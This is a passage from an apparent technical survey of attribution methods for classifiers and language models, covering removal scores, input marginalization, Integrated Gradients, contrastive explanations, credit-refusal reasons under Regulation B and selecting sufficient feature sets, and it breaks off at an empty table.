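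In the last row, both conditions fail. Changing A1 leaves A2 and A3 mismatched, and changing A2 or A3 leaves A1 at 0, so no single change alters the output and every score is zero. The same happens when a bank's model refuses an applicant on two grounds that are each sufficient, such as a low income and several missed payments. Removing A1 and A2 together lowers the probability of class 0 from 1 to 0.75, a score of 2.7 bits after the correction, so the inputs do matter. But their individual scores are all tied, so any top-k list drawn from them is arbitrary.

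The first row has the opposite problem, as do the two coin flips in the loan example. Its three scores add up to 12.3 bits, but removing all three items at once changes the log-odds by only 5.5 bits.

All-zero scores are a practical problem for language models that answer questions from supplied passages. Trinh and colleagues use removal scores to decide whether a passage supports the answer or whether the model's training covers it. Their rule sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest into shares of the total and assigns every passage with less than an equal share to the model's training. If no passage has a positive score, the rule assigns all of them to training. This could happen when two passages state the same fact, and the answer would then seem to come from training even if the model could not have given it without them.

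Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrow sense. A removal score correctly gives the effect of one change to one input, but that effect is the item's contribution only if the item does not duplicate or depend on others. Removing pairs of items would catch the cases in the last row of the table, but it would take 4,950 runs for 100 items and would miss groups of three. Shapley values account for both duplication and dependence by averaging an item's effect over all subsets of the other items.

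### Erasing words and image patches

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied removal to neural networks for language. They erased words, components of word vectors and hidden units, setting erased components to zero. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased, averaged over all test sentences that contained it. In film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 for their best network, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and 3.3 for a simpler one.

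These numbers measure relative change, which weakens premise 2, that they are comparable. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the negative log-probability by 10.5, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.05 multiplies it by only 4.3. Words in sentences that the network classified with near certainty can therefore dominate the ranking.

Negative scores helped find errors. The word with the most negative score was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review. Erasing it reduced the negative log-probability of the correct label by 90%. Other words with strongly negative scores included "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this". The network evidently responded to words that usually signal praise without accounting for their context.

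Li and colleagues also found a case where erasing an item from a trained network and retraining without it led to opposite conclusions. In networks built on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, one of the 50 vector components dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained, another component became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop, so the tasks did not require the component that the original network depended on.

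A single pixel in an image is nearly always predictable from its neighbours, so Zintgraf and colleagues removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and filled them with samples from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels. Each pixel received the average log-odds score of all the patches that contained it. Overall averaging, which pasted in patches from other photographs, gave too much credit to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. With conditional sampling, a pixel scored highly only if it was both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings, and the scores concentrated more on the object.

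Removing a single pixel measurably changed the predictions, although the researchers had expected no effect. The signs of these single-pixel scores were hard to interpret, so they recommend larger patches for telling evidence for a class from evidence against it. The method was slow, averaging between 20 and 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. A 224 by 224 image has about 46,000 positions for a 10 by 10 patch, and ten samples for each position require about 460,000 runs of the classifier.

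### Input marginalization

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) extended conditional averaging to text. It used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, to estimate how likely each word is to appear in a given position. To score a word, the method runs the classifier with each candidate word in its place, averages the resulting probabilities weighted by BERT's likelihoods, and subtracts the log-odds of this average from the log-odds for the original text.

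One example is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. BERT gives the comma a likelihood of 0.890 in that position, "a" 0.009 and "not" 0.002. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the classifier's probability to 0.457, but "not" is so improbable there that the likelihood-weighted average is still 0.978. The comma therefore scores less than 0.1 bits. Replacing words with a zero stand-in, by contrast, often gave high scores to punctuation.

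This kind of score depends on which alternatives are plausible. In "it's a bit disappointing", the word "bit" counted as evidence against the class "negative", because alternatives such as "very" would have made the sentence more negative. Replacing "bit" with zero did not show this effect.

BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, and averaging over all of them means running the classifier once for each. Kim and colleagues saved time by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. They did not consider BERT's blank symbol as a replacement because it did not appear in the classifiers' training data.

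To compare the methods, they replaced the highest-scoring words of 700 film-review sentences one after another and recorded how quickly the class probability fell. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization and 0.528 for the zero stand-in. But the replacement words in this test came from BERT, as they do in input marginalization. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced the advantage, then repeated the test on film reviews, deleting the words instead of replacing them. This reversed the order, with areas of 0.473 for input marginalization and 0.424 for scores from deletion. In each test, the method that removed words the same way as the test scored better. On four further measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

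The researchers also found a weakness in input marginalization that follows from the limit on conditional scores. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997. Human annotators marked "hot" as important for classifying the sentence as a contradiction of another one about preparing cars for racing. Input marginalization gave the word a score near zero, and the score stayed near zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights three times. When a word is this predictable, its score in effect reflects that predictability and almost nothing about the classifier.

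Realistic replacements can still help when many words are removed at once. Pham and colleagues also used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time, and this improved LIME consistently on tests that retrained the classifier. Deleting a single word has only a marginal effect on a classifier's accuracy, so a better replacement may have little to correct, whereas a text with half its words missing is much further from anything in the training data.

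### A probabilistic score for language models

Input marginalization needs two models, the classifier and a language model that estimates which words are plausible. If the model under study is itself a language model, it can do both jobs. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of the token at position i in a prompt as:

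Aᵢ = log [ Pr(response | prompt) / Pr(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The token's place stays in the prompt, but any token of the vocabulary could fill it. The denominator is therefore a conditional average over all candidates v:

Pr(response | token i unknown) = Σ Pr(response | prompt with v at i) × B(v)

B(v) is the probability that v stands at position i given the prompt tokens on both sides. The models in the study generate text from left to right, so they give the probability of v after the earlier tokens but not B(v) itself. Bayes' rule provides it:

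B(v) = Pr(v | earlier tokens) × Pr(later tokens | earlier tokens, v) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers insert each candidate, force the model to continue with the rest of the original prompt and the original response, and record its probabilities at each step.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response is "Paris". Suppose also that "France" has a probability of 0.1 given the rest of the prompt, and that the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 after "France" and 0.001 after any other word. The denominator is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0909, and the score is log₂(0.9/0.0909), or 3.3 bits. By the ratio identity, the response "Paris" also makes "France" 9.9 times as probable, raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.99. These probabilities are guaranteed to be coherent because they all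 come from one model.

A negative score means the response makes the actual token less probable than it was given the prompt alone. The model would have been more likely to give that response if the prompt had contained some other token in its place.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven short prompts and eight small models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The prompts included unfinished stories, questions about a short text and a trick question about the year Albert Einstein visited Mars. In prompts with labelled parts, the labels "Question" and "Sentence" received high scores. The label "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, scored lower.

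Tokens with scores near zero were mostly those for which the context allowed few alternatives. The definition partly explains this, because a token that the context makes nearly certain cannot have a large positive score. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, had more tokens that scored near zero even though the context allowed many alternatives. The researchers interpret such tokens as noise and as a sign that training had not fully converged. This remains a hypothesis, because there were only two older models and both also differ from the others in design and training data.

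In a more direct test, the researchers replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives and generated new responses. The further a token's score was from zero, the more the responses varied. In one case, a small Llama model had answered a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe with "1997" followed by muddled text. The second half of the label "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to an ending that would turn the label into something like "Sentence". This led the researchers to change "Passage" to "Sentence", and the answer became more coherent.

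They also compared the score with five other attribution methods on six of the models, using four measures of faithfulness. In most cases it did better than the others or came close. The deletion measure replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour a score based on replacement, as BERT's replacements favoured input marginalization. Seven prompts are also too few to show how the method would perform on other kinds of text.

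Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't require the analyst to choose a stand-in or a number of samples. However, it takes a lot of computing time, because every prompt token needs one run for each entry in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes about a million runs, compared with 21 for simple deletion. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable candidates, much as Kim and colleagues did with BERT, but they have not yet measured how much time this would save.

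## Choosing the output to explain and the comparison to make

A likelihood contribution is a change in an output of the classifier. The analyst chooses whether that output is the class probability, its logarithm, the log-odds or a raw logit. The analyst also chooses what to compare the prediction with, such as another class or a group of other people. Premise 2, that the scores are comparable and so can rank the items, holds only if every score in a list uses the same output and comparison. Even then, changing the output or comparison for the whole list can put a different item first.

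### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

If the method removes one item at a time, sorting the items from the most positive score to the most negative gives the same order whether the scores are in probability, log-probability or log-odds. Let p be the class probability for the full input and pᵢ the class probability without item i. The item's score is the drop from p to pᵢ, measured on the chosen scale. All the items in one prediction share the same p, so on each scale the score depends only on pᵢ and falls as pᵢ rises. The item whose removal leaves the class least probable therefore ranks first.

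This agreement can break down when the analyst drops the signs and ranks by absolute size. The spam email with "free", "prize" and "meeting", which has a spam probability of 0.81, shows how:

| Word removed | Probability of spam without it | Score in probability | Score in log-probability (bits) | Score in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.35 | +0.46 | +1.22 | +3.00 |
| "prize" | 0.52 | +0.29 | +0.65 | +2.00 |
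| "meeting" | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.24 | −2.32 |

By absolute size, "meeting" ranks second in log-odds but third on the other two scales. With k = 2, the explanation is therefore "free" and "meeting" in log-odds, but "free" and "prize" on the others.

Unlike log-odds, probability has an upper limit. Removing a word that counts against spam can raise the probability from 0.81 by at most 0.19, or 0.30 bits of log-probability, while removing a word that counts for spam can lower it by as much as 0.81. The possible increase shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, so at p = 0.99 no word against the class can score more than 0.01 in probability, however strong its evidence. An unsigned ranking by probability therefore tends to hide the evidence against the class in confident predictions. Listing the evidence for and against the class separately avoids this problem, because probability, log-probability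 and log-odds all rank the words within each list in the same order.

The agreement also requires a single value of pᵢ for each item. If removal means averaging over the values the item could have had, the analyst can average either probabilities or log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give a case in which the log-odds without the item are 0 or 5.8 bits with equal chance. Averaging the log-odds gives 2.9 bits, while averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.5 bits. If removing a second item always leaves 2 bits, the first item ranks higher than the second if the analyst averages probabilities and lower if they average log-odds.

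### Averages over many predictions

A ranking for a whole dataset averages each item's scores over many predictions. Its order can depend on whether the scores are measured in log-odds or probability, even when items are ranked by signed score. Suppose two emails both contain "refund" and "lottery". In the first, which has a spam probability of 0.60, removing "refund" lowers the log-odds of spam by 1 bit and removing "lottery" changes nothing. In the second, which has a spam probability of 0.998, removing "lottery" lowers the log-odds by 2 bits and removing "refund" changes nothing. Averaged over both emails, "lottery" ranks first in log-odds (1 bit against 0.5), but "refund" ranks first in probability (about 0.086 against 0.003).

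Within each email, every scale ranks the words in the same order. But averaged over both emails, "lottery" ranks higher in log-odds (1 bit versus 0.5), while "refund" ranks higher in probability (0.086 versus 0.003). The log-odds average gives a bit the same weight in every email, whereas the probability average gives most weight to emails that the classifier was unsure about. Both averages are valid, but someone who wants to know which words could change the filter's decisions would probably prefer the probability average.

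*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the same effect in a summary of many predictions by one model, where the important inputs rank differently for log-odds than for probability. The paper adds that non-technical colleagues often find probabilities easier to understand.

A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be revealed, so changing the output scale can change the inputs' ranking even within one prediction. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs. An input's Shapley value depends only on that input's own value when the output is in log-odds, but it also depends on the values of all the other inputs when the output is a probability. The paper also explains the yes-or-no decision produced by applying a cut-off, for which two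 nearly identical cases on opposite sides of the cut-off can receive very different Shapley values.

### Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods don't remove anything. They measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, one of the best-known, starts from a baseline input x₀, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At each step it computes the slope of the output f with respect to every item. The score of item i is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

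Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

If f is smooth enough, the scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness.

Explaining the probability p instead of the log-odds gives more weight to the part of the path where p is near 0.5. This is because the slope of p equals the slope of the log-odds (in natural units) times p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

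Suppose that item A affects the log-odds only in the first half of the path, raising them from 0 to 2 bits, and item B affects them only in the second half, raising them from 2 to 5 bits. B ranks first in log-odds, with 3 bits to A's 2, but A ranks first in probability, with an increase of 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80) to B's 0.17 (from 0.80 to 0.97). Resetting one item at a time to its baseline would rank B first on every scale. This reversal cannot happen in logistic regression, because the slopes of the log-odds are constant and the extra factor shrinks them all in the same proportion.

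With more than two classes, a score for a single raw logit is not a likelihood contribution, because an item that raises every logit equally gets a high score without changing any probability. The slope of the log-probability avoids this problem by subtracting the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities of their classes.

### The Attribution Contract experiments

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter in a language model. His "Attribution Contract" specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the items that can receive credit. The experiments change one of these at a time.

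The main model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which answered the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and ranked the prompt tokens three times, changing only the score of the generated token:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
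|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders. The last row is the most surprising, because a token's log-probability always rises and falls with its probability, so removing one prompt token at a time would have given the same signed order for both. With Integrated Gradients, though, the two orders typically shared about two of their top five tokens.

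Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path, and slopes do not capture these jumps. In a test on 60 questions with 200 steps per path, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in the logit by a median of 47%. Keeping the original selection along the whole path reduced the median error to 17%. The experiments cover only short answers and one attribution method, so the correlations could be higher or lower for longer answers or other methods.

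### Credit for the model's own words

A language model's own earlier tokens can receive credit for the next one, as in the French translation of "The dog is black". In Nguyen's experiment, the earlier tokens received 29% of the total credit, ignoring signs, the question received 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text, which tends to receive a lot of credit even though it carries no content.

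Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such scores as an account of how the prompt led to the answer. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. The scores attribute the false word mostly to the preceding words of the summary and only slightly to the document. The document may still have contributed to the error by influencing those preceding words. The scores wouldn't show this, because they explain only how the model predicted one word from everything before it.

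An analyst can find the passages that best explain the false word by keeping the generated words fixed and assigning credit only to the document. Nguyen reran the 120 questions this way. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the top five overlapped by 56%. Excluding the generated words therefore changed the order of the prompt tokens as well as shortening the list.

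Even the new scores measure only what the prompt contributes once the earlier words of the answer are given. If a misleading sentence in the document caused the model to begin "The company was founded in", the scores miss that influence because those words are already fixed. Explaining the whole answer can capture it, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A prompt token then receives credit for its effect on every word. This suits questions about the prompt, but it doesn't show which word of the answer a passage affected.

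### The class to compare with

Log-odds normally compare a class with all the others combined. With three or more classes, the item that best separates the predicted class from the rest may not help separate it from the next most likely class.

Consider a naive Bayes filter that sorts mail into newsletters, spam and personal mail:

| Class | Share of all mail | Emails with "unsubscribe" | Emails with "edition" |
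|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Spam | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Personal | 80% | 1% | 10% |

For an email with both words, the filter returns 0.78 for newsletter, 0.20 for spam and 0.02 for personal mail. Treating one word at a time as unknown gives these scores for "newsletter", in bits:

| Comparison | "unsubscribe" | "edition" |
|---|---|---|
| All other mail | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Spam, the runner-up | 0 | 2.0 |
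| Personal mail | 6.3 | 2.0 |

"Unsubscribe" ranks first when newsletters are compared with all other mail because it rules out personal mail, which would otherwise be the most probable class. But it is equally common in newsletters and spam, so a list containing only "unsubscribe" wouldn't explain why the filter didn't classify the email as spam.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue, following the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton, that an explanation should answer "why y rather than y′?". Their version of the weight of evidence therefore allows any alternative hypothesis in place of "not h".

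*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers. It divides the difference between two classes' logits among automatically extracted visual concepts. It distinguishes concepts that affect both classes alike, as "unsubscribe" does here, from concepts that affect only one or push the two in opposite directions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method revealed behaviour that was specific to pairs of classes and that ordinary concept scores missed.

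The paper recommends comparing the predicted class with one other class when the prediction is wrong or has a small margin. The natural choice is the correct class for a misclassification and the runner-up for a small margin. When a classifier confidently picks one of a thousand classes, there may be no obvious class to compare against, and a ranking against all the others would be more useful than one against a single arbitrary class.

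### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders in the United States that refuse credit to give applicants the principal reasons or tell them of their right to receive those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation. A 2026 amendment did not change the comparisons used to identify the principal reasons. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, effective July 21, which concern discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

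The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways to select reasons from a credit score. Both calculate how far the applicant's score on each factor falls below an average, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

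These two methods can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard has a passing score of 145 points and most applicants pass comfortably. An applicant with 105 points compares with the two groups as follows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passing | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 25 |
| Use of available credit | 30 | 45 | 15 | 65 | 35 |
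| Length of credit history | 35 | 43 | 8 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 148 | 43 | 175 | 70 |

The main reason is payment history when the applicant is compared with applicants who just passed, but use of available credit when the comparison is with all applicants. Heavy use of credit is common among people near the passing score, so it doesn't set this applicant apart from them. Two lenders using the same scorecard could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons, both by methods approved in the commentary, even though the scorecard is a plain sum and every number is exact.

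A notice could list all three factors here. But the commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so with a longer scorecard, the choice of reference group can determine which factors the notice leaves out. The notice also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone who reads "payment history" may not know whose payment history the lender compared theirs with.

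Neither comparison shows the applicant how to get approved. If this applicant's payment history rose to the average of those who just passed, the total would be 125, still 20 points short. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither method measures the distance to the decision boundary. They contrast principal reasons, which identify what counted most against an applicant, with counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income. They also note that it is unclear whether lenders use the two methods in the commentary.

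The choice of comparison applicants matters even when all of them narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They used Shapley values to divide up the difference in log-odds between each refused applicant and 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's decision trees. Switching from random to similar applicants changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true probabilities changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison applicants mattered more than the model's errors.

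In the most pronounced case, the applicant had one account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. The random references also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had ever been at least 30 days late. Compared with these references, late payment contributed 2.7 bits to the estimated odds of default and use of credit contributed −0.1 bits. The similar references had all paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, use of credit contributed 1.6 bits and late payment 0.9 bits. The order of the two factors reversed because a factor contributes less when the references match the applicant more closely on it.

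Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for references close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help applicants see where they fell short of the standard. Comparing them with people who passed easily would point to differences that approval didn't require. The paper examines a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, which allows references close to the passing score, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

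Choosing a suitable reference group doesn't determine how to rank factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 natural units, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments independently add 3 units, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to credit history and use of credit, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would remove all 4 units. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

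Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example, but it would give no credit to two factors that are each enough to trigger a penalty, such as the low income and missed payments in the earlier refusal example. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders that rank by Shapley values to justify using shares of a joint effect to decide which reasons an applicant sees, but don't propose a replacement rule.

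## From a ranked list to a selected set of inputs

A credit notice has room for about four reasons, and most other explanations have to be just as short. Cutting off a ranking after k items turns scores for single items into a claim about a group, namely that the first k items together account for the prediction (premise 3). Whether this is true depends on how the items interact and on what "account for" means. Researchers had already faced the problem of interacting items when choosing which measurements to give a classifier.

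### Selecting inputs for a whole dataset

The simplest kind of classical feature selection scores each input on the training data, sorts the inputs by score and keeps the same top inputs for every case. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) classes this as a filter, a step that runs before training and does not depend on which classifier will use the inputs. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) instead recommends a wrapper, which trains the classifier on many candidate sets of inputs and keeps the set with the best estimated accuracy. A wrapper that adds or drops one input at a time may need a number of training runs proportional to the square of the number of inputs.

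Filters take much less computation, but they can select poor inputs. John and colleagues imagine medical records that include each patient's social security number. A filter that searches for the smallest set of inputs that determines the diagnosis would select this number alone, because it identifies every patient in the data. A classifier trained on that number alone would be useless for new patients.

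One filter uses likelihood contributions directly. Xu and Setiono (2015), in *Gene selection for cancer classification using a hybrid of univariate and multivariate*, describe the LIK score, which Keller and colleagues introduced in 2000 to rank genes. For a gene with value xᵢ in patient i, and two types of cancer a and b, the score is:

LIK(a over b) = Σ [log p(xᵢ | a) − log p(xᵢ | b)], summed over the training patients with type a

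Each term is the weight of evidence for type a that the gene provides in one patient. A matching score for b over a sums the corresponding terms over the other patients. The method assumes that both types are equally common, that a gene's values follow a normal distribution within each type, and that the values are independent.

A gene near the top of the ranking for the dataset can be irrelevant to an individual diagnosis. Suppose a gene averages 1 in type a and 0 in type b, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A patient with type a adds 0.72 bits on average, so 27 such patients give a score of 19.5 bits, but a patient whose value is 0.5 adds nothing.

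LIK also doesn't account for overlap between genes, so an exact copy of the best gene would rank second. Xu and Setiono tested the effect of this on 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples. When they selected genes by LIK alone, naive Bayes needed more than 21 genes to perform well. They then took the 40 genes with the highest scores, trained a support vector machine (a classifier that here gives each gene a weight), dropped the gene with the smallest weight and repeated. Three genes were enough for perfect accuracy. Ranking the genes first saved a lot of computation, because the computation needed for ranking grows in proportion to the number of genes, while that for repeated elimination grows at least with the square of that number.

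In a second dataset with four classification tasks, the combination beat LIK alone on three, but the top four genes by LIK did better on the fourth. Perfect accuracy on so few patients is also weak evidence that a set is the right one. For leukaemia, Xu and Setiono found another set of four genes that was just as accurate and shared only two genes with the first.

John and colleagues distinguish two degrees of relevance to describe such interchangeable inputs. An input is strongly relevant if removing it from the full set changes the class probabilities in some case. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some smaller set changes the class probabilities. Their example has five binary inputs. The class is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because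 either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. A good selection contains X₁ and either X₂ or X₄.

### Three standards of sufficiency

For a single prediction, there are two versions of the task. One fixes k and looks for the k items that best preserve the prediction, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, call instancewise feature selection. The other fixes a standard and looks for the smallest set of items that meets it. Researchers use three main standards:

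- *Same decision.* The classifier still chooses the class when stand-ins replace all the other items. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, require the class probability to stay above a chosen threshold.
- *Probability threshold.* The classifier chooses the same class in at least a given share of random completions, which are inputs that keep the selected items and fill in the rest at random.
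- *Guarantee.* The classifier chooses the same class in every possible completion.

An example from *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows that the size of the smallest sufficient set depends on the standard for sufficiency. A model with five binary inputs computes 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ and returns class 1 if the total is at least 5. For the values (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the total is 6. If zeros replace the missing inputs, x₁ alone gives a total of 5, which preserves the class. If the missing inputs are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, x₁ alone preserves the class in half of the completions, x₁ and x₃ in seven-eighths, and x₁, x₃ and x₄ in all of them. The smallest sufficient set therefore has one input when zeros replace the missing ones, two when the class must hold in at least 80% of random completions, and three when it must hold in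 all of them.

The first of these results also depends on the stand-in. Replacing x₃ with zero has no effect, because its value was already zero. If the stand-in is instead the average value, 0.5, keeping only x₁ gives a total of just 4.5, so preserving the decision requires a second input, either x₃ or x₄.

In the film review, an empty set of items can meet the same-decision standard. With every item set to zero, the classifier still predicts "positive", with a probability of 0.52 that comes from the constant alone. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default decision, and their method returns no set for it.

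A list of inputs that guarantees the prediction tends to be long. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 binary inputs, all equal to 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. The first input alone preserves the class in more than 99.9999% of random completions, but a guarantee requires 251 inputs, the first and any 250 of the others. Most readers would prefer the shorter list, though that percentage is calculated by treating the other inputs as independent coin flips. If the other 999 were all 0 in a tenth of real cases, the first input alone would fail to preserve the class in those cases.

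A guaranteed set may also have to include evidence against the predicted class. The film review contains only two negative words, and the set has to include that count because otherwise a completion could contain twenty. A list of the items that most favour "positive" would omit the count.

### When sorting finds the best set

Premise 3 is safest for additive scores. Suppose the log-odds are a constant plus one contribution per item, and removing an item sets its contribution to zero. Then no other k items give higher log-odds than the k items with the largest contributions. Any other set of k items contains some item i from outside the top k and lacks some item j from the top k. Replacing i with j cannot lower the log-odds, because j contributes at least as much as i. At most k such replacements turn the set into the top k.

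So if the top k items fall short of a threshold, every other set of k items does too. Taking items from the top of the ranking until they reach the threshold therefore gives a smallest sufficient set. This holds for naive Bayes if it skips unknown words, and for logistic regression if the stand-ins are fixed and each contribution is the weight times the difference between the item's value and its stand-in. The film review's scores compare each item with zero, so they are in the right order only if removal also sets items to zero.

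Subercaseaux and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models whose missing binary inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the prediction is class 1, an input's score is its weight if its value is 1 and minus its weight if its value is 0. For class 0, the signs are reversed. The scores in their five-input example are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Input x₃ ranks second although its value of 0 adds nothing to the total, because a value of 1 would have subtracted 3.

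By the theorem, no set of k items is more likely to preserve the class than the k items with the highest scores. In the example, x₁ and x₃ preserve it in seven-eighths of completions, and the next best pair, x₁ and x₄, in five-eighths.

The proof again swaps items. Suppose the model predicts class 1, items i and j both have the value 1, and j has the larger weight. Let T be the amount that the two must add for the total to reach the threshold, which depends on the other missing items. If the explanation keeps j and leaves i random, the probability of class 1 is:

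½ P(wᵢ + wⱼ ≥ T) + ½ P(wⱼ ≥ T)

Keeping i and leaving j random gives the same first term, but the second becomes ½ P(wᵢ ≥ T), which cannot be larger because wᵢ is smaller. Similar arguments cover the other combinations of values.

The first terms are equal only because each missing item has the same chance of being 1. Suppose item A has a weight of 10 and is 1 in 90% of cases, item B has a weight of 1 and is 1 in 50%, and both must be 1 to reach the model's threshold of 11. Showing only A preserves the class in 50% of completions, while showing only B preserves it in 90%. Sorting by weight, or by contribution relative to each item's average, puts A first. Sorting by removal scores in log-probability would put B first, since B scores 1 bit and A scores 0.15, but this example doesn't show that removal scores are optimal in general. Subercaseaux and colleagues expect that unequal probabilities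 will require new techniques.

Even when sorting puts the inputs in the right order, we still have to find how many to keep. Computing the share of completions that preserve the class exactly is intractable for large linear models, so the researchers estimate it by sampling and use binary search to find the shortest sufficient list. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, but very quickly as the required precision increases. With 500 inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure already require a lot of computation.

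For decision trees, computing the share of completions is easy, but finding the smallest set is hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set even close to the smallest size. This limit also applies to neural networks, so a sorted list is a heuristic for both kinds of classifier.

### Redundant and complementary items

Sorting inputs by their individual scores can fail because the top inputs may carry the same information. Suppose a spam filter has learned the correct probabilities, including how words depend on one another, and treats missing words as unknown. As before, 40% of mail is spam. "Las" and "Vegas" always occur together and are four times as common in spam. "Winner" is independent of them within each class and three times as common in spam. Scored alone, "Las" and "Vegas" get 2 bits each and "winner" gets 1.6. The top two words are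 therefore "Las" and "Vegas", but "Vegas" adds no information once "Las" is known.

It can also fail because two items matter only together, like the two coin flips in the loan example. For example, a fraud detector might handle bank cards from two equally common countries, used for purchases in the same two countries. It gives a fraud probability of 0.95 if the card and purchase countries differ and 0.05 if they match (an exclusive-or pattern), so either country by itself leaves the probability at 0.5. A purchase at night is independent evidence that by itself raises the probability to 0.6. For a night-time purchase with different countries, the time of day therefore ranks first and the two countries tie at zero.

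| Problem | Top two, scored alone | Class probability | Best two | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
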